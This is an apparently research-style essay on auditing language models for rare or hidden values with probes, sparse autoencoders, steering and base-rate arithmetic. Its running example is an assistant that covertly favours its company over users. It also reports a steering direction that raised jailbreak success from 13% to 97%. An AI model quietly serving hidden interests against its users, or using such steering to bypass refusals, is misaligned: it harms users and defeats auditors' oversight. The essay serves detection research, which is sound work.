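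A researcher with few natural examples can generate more. For each value in *BACH-V*, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about the value and 400 unrelated to it. Instructing the model to show or avoid a behaviour can also make a direction stable with few examples. In Braun's experiments, ten pairs with such instructions usually gave a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the one from 500 pairs, but these directions steered no better than those from plain questions. A direction can be stable because it reflects the instruction or the generator's writing style, in which case more examples of the same kind won't bring it closer to the value.

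The correction for overlap depends on the same estimates. Suppose a rare value has a true cosine of 0.7 with care. We know the care direction exactly, but have only 20 pairs for the rare value, with R = 4. By the formula, our estimated direction for the rare value has a cosine of 0.76 with the true one, and its measured cosine with care is 0.53 rather than 0.7.

If we steer towards the rare value and correct for care, the care reading doesn't change, because the push is perpendicular to the care direction, which we know exactly. But a push of a given length moves the rare value only about 64% as far as it would if we knew both directions exactly, and much of the rest of the push is random error.

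Steering care without moving the rare value is harder. The correction sets the change along the rare value's measured direction to zero, but the reading along its true direction still rises by 0.42 for each unit of care, compared with 0.70 for a plain push. The Gram matrix would not show this leak. So anyone who steers a common value needs to check whether nearby rarer values also change in the model's answers, using texts in which those values appear without the common one.

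## Can an audit find a rare or subtle value?

Suppose an auditor suspects that a company's AI assistant puts the company's interests ahead of the user's in a small share of its answers. The auditor can train a probe for this loyalty, search the activations for patterns without using labels, or test the assistant's behaviour. All three methods can miss a rare value, and the first two can also find one that has no effect on what the assistant does.

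### What a successful probe shows

A probe that works on new texts shows that the activations contain information about loyalty. But any model that reads novels well must have such information, whether or not loyalty is one of its own values.

The probe may not have found loyalty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that a probe can succeed by picking up something that merely correlates with its target or, if it is flexible enough, by fitting noise. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories that may instead identify individual words. A loyalty probe could similarly respond to words like "team" and "oath".

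A model may contain information that it doesn't use. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to pick the right answer from about 50 candidates. When it picked the wrong one, a probe on its final layer still found the right one 74% of the time. Models also differ in how much they use what a probe can read. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for directions that link a concept to the broader one it belongs to. In two Llama models, these directions both predicted the relation and controlled the output fairly well, but in Qwen3 14B they often predicted the relation while having little control over the output.

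Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined which parts of a successful probe matter. They took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and instructed the model to answer deceptively when judging factual statements. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features twice, once by how closely each aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to that feature. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common.

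The team then removed 16 features that ranked high on both lists, which changed 13% of the answers. Removing 54 such features changed 27%. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. This comparison favours the shared features, because the team had picked them partly for their influence on the answer. When the team ranked features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed, with removal of the shared features changing 12.2% of answers and removal of the probe-only features changing 8.5%.

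In a test on 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". This made the model more likely to answer "False", but not more accurate. So if an auditor removes a loyalty direction and the answers change, the auditor still has to check whether they became less loyal or just different.

### What a failed probe shows

A probe can fail because the model lacks the information, but also because the auditor had too few examples, looked for a straight boundary where the model uses a curved one, or compared the wrong sets of texts.

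The number of examples is the easiest of these to check. If the test contains n loyal texts and n others, the AUC of a worthless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about

1 / √(6n)

With 20 texts of each kind, the standard error of the AUC under chance is 0.09, so a probe needs an AUC of about 0.68 before the auditor can rule out chance at the 5% level. Loyalty's median AUC in Yu and colleagues' base models was only 0.57. To detect a signal that weak four times out of five, an auditor would need about 270 test texts of each kind.

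The auditor can look for a curved boundary by training a more flexible probe, then training it again on shuffled labels as a control. It is harder to rule out that the auditor chose the wrong comparison. An assistant might distinguish "good for my operator" from "bad for my operator" without having any general direction for loyalty, just as the Othello network tracked "mine or yours" more cleanly than "black or white".

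The auditor may also have looked in the wrong place. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, copying the activations at the objects' positions from one image to another changed the model's count, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count well from the same positions, but copying the activations no longer had any effect.

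Many of these explanations can apply at once, as an experiment on legal principles shows. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.5 rate how much each of five principles, such as free expression and due process, drove the decisions in landmark US Supreme Court cases. The experimenter then prompted several open models, in base and instruct versions, with the facts of 49 cases, a list of the five principles and a question about how the court should rule, and used regressions to try to predict the ratings from each model's activations at the last token of the prompt.

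For nearly all the instruct models, the predictions beat regressions on shuffled ratings more than 99% of the time. The base models' predictions did not reliably beat them. The experimenter concluded that models often come to represent legal principles only during post-training.

That may be true, but an instruct model prepares its answer at the last token of the prompt, and a base model may not be preparing one. It could have the same information at the tokens that describe the case. With only 49 cases and thousands of coordinates, the regression could also miss a weaker signal. The successes are ambiguous too, because a model that recognises *Roe v. Wade* may be recalling the decision rather than weighing the principles. Yu and colleagues found directions for moral foundations in every base model they tested, so abstract moral distinctions don't always require post-training.

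Steering gave erratic results even where the regression had worked. In 25 tests on Gemma 2 27B, pushing towards a principle introduced it into 11 opinions and lowered its rank in 4. Pushing away from a principle removed it from 5 opinions but made it more prominent in 7. For *Roe v. Wade*, free expression appeared in the opinion in both steering directions.

### One response in a thousand

A good probe can still give mostly false alarms when the value is rare. Suppose the assistant favours the company in 1 of 1,000 responses, and a probe catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 responses, 100 show the value, and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the other 99,900. Only 95 of its 5,090 flags are real, or about 2 in 100.

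The same result follows from odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share caught / share falsely flagged)

Here the odds before are 1 to 999, and a flag multiplies them by 0.95/0.05 = 19, which makes them about 1 to 53. A second check with the same error rates multiplies them by 19 again, provided its errors are independent of the first detector's. The table compares several options for the same 100,000 responses:

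| Procedure | Real flags | False flags | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Better detector, 0.5% false alarms | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| Better detector, 0.1% false alarms | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Original detector, stricter threshold | 58 | 100 | 37% |
| Two independent checks | 90 | 250 | 27% |
| Two checks with related errors | 90 | 1,499 | 5.7% |

If the readings follow bell curves of equal width, as assumed in the fourth row, then raising the threshold until only 0.1% of other responses set off the detector makes it miss more than a third of the real cases.

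In the last row, the second check repeats 30% of the first one's false alarms instead of 5%. Such overlap is realistic, because two probes trained on the same examples will probably both mistake deference to authority for loyalty. A different kind of second check, such as asking another model to compare the response with the company's interests, is more likely to make different mistakes.

The original detector is also much better than most detectors of moral values. On the same bell-curve assumption, a detector that catches 95% of cases with a 5% false-alarm rate has an AUC of 0.99. Skórski's classifier for loyalty in English Reddit posts had an AUC of 0.785. If an auditor set such a classifier to catch half of the loyal responses, it would also flag about 13% of the others. If 1 in 1,000 responses were loyal, fewer than 4 in every 1,000 flags would be correct.

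*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured the same effect for AI agents under attack. One detector had an AUC of 0.879 and was used with a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. When attacks made up 2% of cases, 7.6% of its alerts were real, and this fell to 0.4% when attacks made up 0.1% of cases.

The type of harmless cases used in the test mattered about as much. At the 2% rate, 11.7% of alerts were real if all the harmless cases were ordinary, but 3.9% were real if they were all difficult. For loyalty, the difficult cases are texts about authority, so a test that uses ordinary conversation as its harmless cases will overestimate precision if many real users ask about bosses and rules.

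The auditor can also test the detector where the value is more common. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this for detecting fraud, by limiting checks to important decisions such as large transfers. Similarly, the assistant's auditor can look only at questions where the company's interests conflict with the user's, such as requests for refunds or comparisons with a competitor. If the assistant favours the company in 1 of 20 such answers, half of the original detector's flags are correct.

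Even if only 1 in 1,000 responses shows the value, the detector saves a lot of reading. A person who reads 160 randomly chosen flagged responses has a 95% chance of finding at least one real case. Without the detector, they would have to read about 3,000 responses for the same chance. But the number of flags alone isn't enough to establish that the value is present. The detector flags 5.09% of responses if the value is present and 5.00% if it isn't, and few auditors know the false-alarm rate that precisely.

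### Searching without labels

Everything so far assumes that the auditor knows which value to look for. Sparse autoencoders can also suggest values that nobody thought of, because they learn their features without labels. *Position* (2025) argues that they should be used to discover unknown concepts. However, they tend to miss rare concepts.

The best-known evidence comes from 2024, when researchers trained three sparse autoencoders of different sizes on Claude 3 Sonnet. They checked whether particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own features. Common ones almost always did, and rare ones usually did not. A concept had an even chance of getting its own feature if it appeared about once in every N tokens, where N was the number of features in active use. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need an autoencoder with about a billion active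 features to have an even chance.

We can apply this rule to loyalty, although the researchers derived it from single words. If about 2 passages in 10,000 concern loyalty, as we guessed earlier, the theme comes up about once in a million tokens. A dictionary would then need about a million active features to have an even chance of containing one for loyalty. Yu and colleagues found no clear loyalty feature in a dictionary with about 131,000.

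A model can have a concept even if the dictionary has no feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. The model may represent a rare concept by combining common ones, so loyalty to a company might appear as a mixture of features for business, promises and group membership, none of which would alarm an auditor. It is also unclear whether a concept's chance of getting a feature depends on its frequency in the model's training text or in the autoencoder's, because the two were very similar for Claude 3 Sonnet.

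Later work suggests that sparse autoencoders miss rare features even when they have room for all of them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. The most common was active in about 1 of 16 samples and the rarest in about 1 of 300,000. They gave the autoencoders exactly 3,200 features, one for each true feature. Three of the four designs found 7–9% of the true features and the best found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most frequent. Yet every design reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations, which many researchers would consider a good result.

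The test was harder than a real model would be in one respect, because it had 3,200 features in only 100 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about ±0.1, several times the figure for a real model. Three of the designs found almost nothing even when all the features were equally common, so rarity wasn't the only difficulty.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used a larger artificial test with 16,384 features, some of them correlated, in 768 dimensions. They recommend autoencoders with 4,096 features, because autoencoders for language models always have fewer features than the model does. An autoencoder of that size can match at most a quarter of the true features individually. None of the designs they tested scored perfectly, even though the test's rarest features had a base rate of about 1 in 2,000 samples, far more common than the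 loyalty in our example.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives an example of a missing feature from a set of bird photos. Very few of the photos showed purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved with the feature that best matched that concept showed them. The paper attributes this to the autoencoder having too few examples to learn a separate feature.

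### Better ways to find rare features

One remedy is to train the autoencoder on text where the concept is less rare. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) starts with a small set of examples from one subject, finds related text in the model's training data, and trains on that. The resulting autoencoders captured a larger number of rare concepts than ones trained on general text. An auditor could do the same with text about employees, rivals and conflicts of interest. But the auditor needs some idea of where the value will appear, so the method helps more with a suspected value than with an unknown one.

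Ordinary dictionary training updates a feature's direction only when the feature is active, so a feature active in 1 of 10,000 tokens is learned roughly a thousand times more slowly than one active in 1 of 10. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) rescale the updates to cancel this difference.

It also weighs features against each other as explanations for an activation. If care and fairness have overlapping directions, an ordinary autoencoder may detect both in a text that is only about care. In their method, once care accounts for the activation, the evidence for fairness falls. The team proved that a single fixed reading of the activation cannot in general do this correctly when two directions overlap.

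On artificial data, the method detected rare features with few misses or false alarms. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, it beat the other autoencoders at detecting concepts with a single feature, and it matched published ones after training on about 6 million tokens, while they had trained on 8 billion. But equal learning speed cannot make up for missing examples, and by the earlier guess, 6 million tokens would contain only six or seven passages about loyalty.

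Even a feature that seems to represent loyalty needs testing. Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These scored about as well as fully trained ones on the interpretability of their features (0.87 against 0.90) and on changing one fact without changing others (0.73 against 0.72). A convincing description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that concept.

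If an auditor already has labelled examples, an ordinary probe is usually a better tool than a sparse autoencoder. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two on 113 classification tasks, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. They expected autoencoder features to help most when data were poor, so they tested with as few as two training examples, with classes as rare as 5%, and with up to half the labels corrupted. On average, adding autoencoder features to the available methods brought no meaningful gain in any condition. The rarest class they tested was still 50 times more common than a value that shows in 1 of 1,000 responses.

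In one example, a feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. An auditor who relied on a similarly narrow feature for loyalty might find nothing in conversations in other languages.

### Values a model is told to have

Role-play is an easy way to get examples of a rare value. The auditor instructs the model to be loyal to the company, records its activations, and looks for the same pattern in ordinary use. But a model following an instruction may work somewhat differently from one that learned the value in training.

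Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared how models express Schwartz's ten values with and without an instruction to prioritise a value. They collected 26,334 real user queries relevant to those values and had models answer each one both ways. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each answer expressed the value. For each value, they computed one difference of means from the uninstructed answers (the "intrinsic" direction) and another from the instructed answers (the "prompted" direction).

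The two directions overlapped for every value. To see what each contributed on its own, Han and colleagues subtracted the part it shared with the other and steered with the remainder. The table gives the average rise in the intended value in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, across the ten values and five languages:

| Direction | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Open answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.74 | 0.98 |
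| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Intrinsic, shared part removed | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Prompted, shared part removed | 1.62 | 0.52 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the prompted direction keeps much more of its effect on its own than the intrinsic direction does. This holds for the questionnaire, where the prompted direction kept 73% of its effect and the intrinsic direction kept 27%, but in open answers each kept about half. The remainders are also shorter than the original directions, so some of the loss may come from a weaker push.

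The parts that are not shared respond to different things. In the intrinsic case, neurons for achievement respond to situations such as personal projects and overcoming setbacks, even when the text doesn't mention achievement. In the prompted case, neurons for security respond more to obvious words such as "warning" and "threat". A loyalty probe built from role-play might therefore detect an assistant that talks about loyalty but miss one that quietly recommends the company's product.

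Role-play also adds a willingness to follow instructions, which isn't itself a value. Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one for each of the ten values, and the resulting directions were similar, with an average cosine of 0.48. Steering along their average made models more obedient to harmful instructions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised the success rate of one set of attacks from 13% to 97%. Pan and colleagues interpreted the component their four personas shared as a tendency to be opinionated, but it may partly be the same willingness to follow instructions. A role-play probe for loyalty could therefore flag a model that is only obedient.

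Han and colleagues tested steering, not how well a prompted direction detects an unprompted value. Detection and steering often use different directions, so their results don't prove that role-play probes fail, but they are a reason to test those probes on unprompted answers.

The alternative, using only unprompted answers, is hard for a rare value. If the value appears in 1 of 1,000 responses, collecting 140 examples would take about 140,000 responses. These would also need labels, and a labelling model with the original detector's error rates would add more than 50 false examples for every real one. The resulting direction would mostly reflect whatever causes the labelling model's false positives.

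### Can a representation reveal the training text?

An auditor who can't see a model's training data might hope to infer from its activations whether it trained on many texts promoting a value. A similar inference works to some extent for facts. Merullo and colleagues measured how well a linear map captured facts about a term, such as who the lead singer of "The Beatles" was. They then trained a regression to estimate from this measurement how often the term appeared in the training text. The estimates were approximate, but much better than estimates from the model's accuracy and the probabilities it gave its answers. The regression also carried over to another model with different training data.

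Values are much harder, because nobody has the counts needed to fit such a regression. And if the quality of a value's direction levels off above some frequency, as it does for facts, auditors can't use it to tell a common value from a very common one.

The signal would probably also be faint. In Li and colleagues' experiment, even a large amount of 4chan text barely raised the average accuracy of the toxicity probes, and differences between model families are often larger than that. Comparing saved versions of the same model might still be useful. If a loyalty probe suddenly improved from one version to the next, the auditor would know which part of the training data to inspect.

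### An order of checks for one value

For the company assistant, an audit could go in this order:

1. Write cases that separate loyalty from its neighbours. In one, a manager orders staff to hide a fault that will ruin the company, so obedience and loyalty point to different actions. Have people label the cases before any model does.
2. Test behaviour. Ask for the same advice twice, swapping the company's product with a rival's, and check whether the recommendation follows the name. If 3,000 independent answers show no favouritism, the rate on questions of that kind is probably below 1 in 1,000. Include dilemmas and ordinary requests as well as a questionnaire, since Han and colleagues' directions had different effects in different formats.
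3. Train a copy of the assistant to favour the company in a small share of its answers, and run the remaining checks on the copy too. If they miss the planted value, they can't rule it out in the original.
4. Train one probe on unprompted answers and another on role-play, and test each on the other's texts. If both fail, try more examples, other layers and tokens, a different comparison set and a more flexible probe before concluding that the value is absent.
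5. Search a sparse autoencoder's features for anything that is more active when the company's interests are at stake, preferably with an autoencoder trained on business text. Treat what turns up as a suggestion to test, and don't count an empty search as evidence of absence.
6. Set the detector's threshold on ordinary conversations that include many about authority. Estimate what share of flags would be real at several plausible rates, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Pass the flags to a second check of a different kind, then have people read a sample.
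7. Remove the direction that the probe found and repeat the product swap. If the direction drives the favouritism, the recommendations should stop following the company's name, while answers to the cases about obedience should stay the same.
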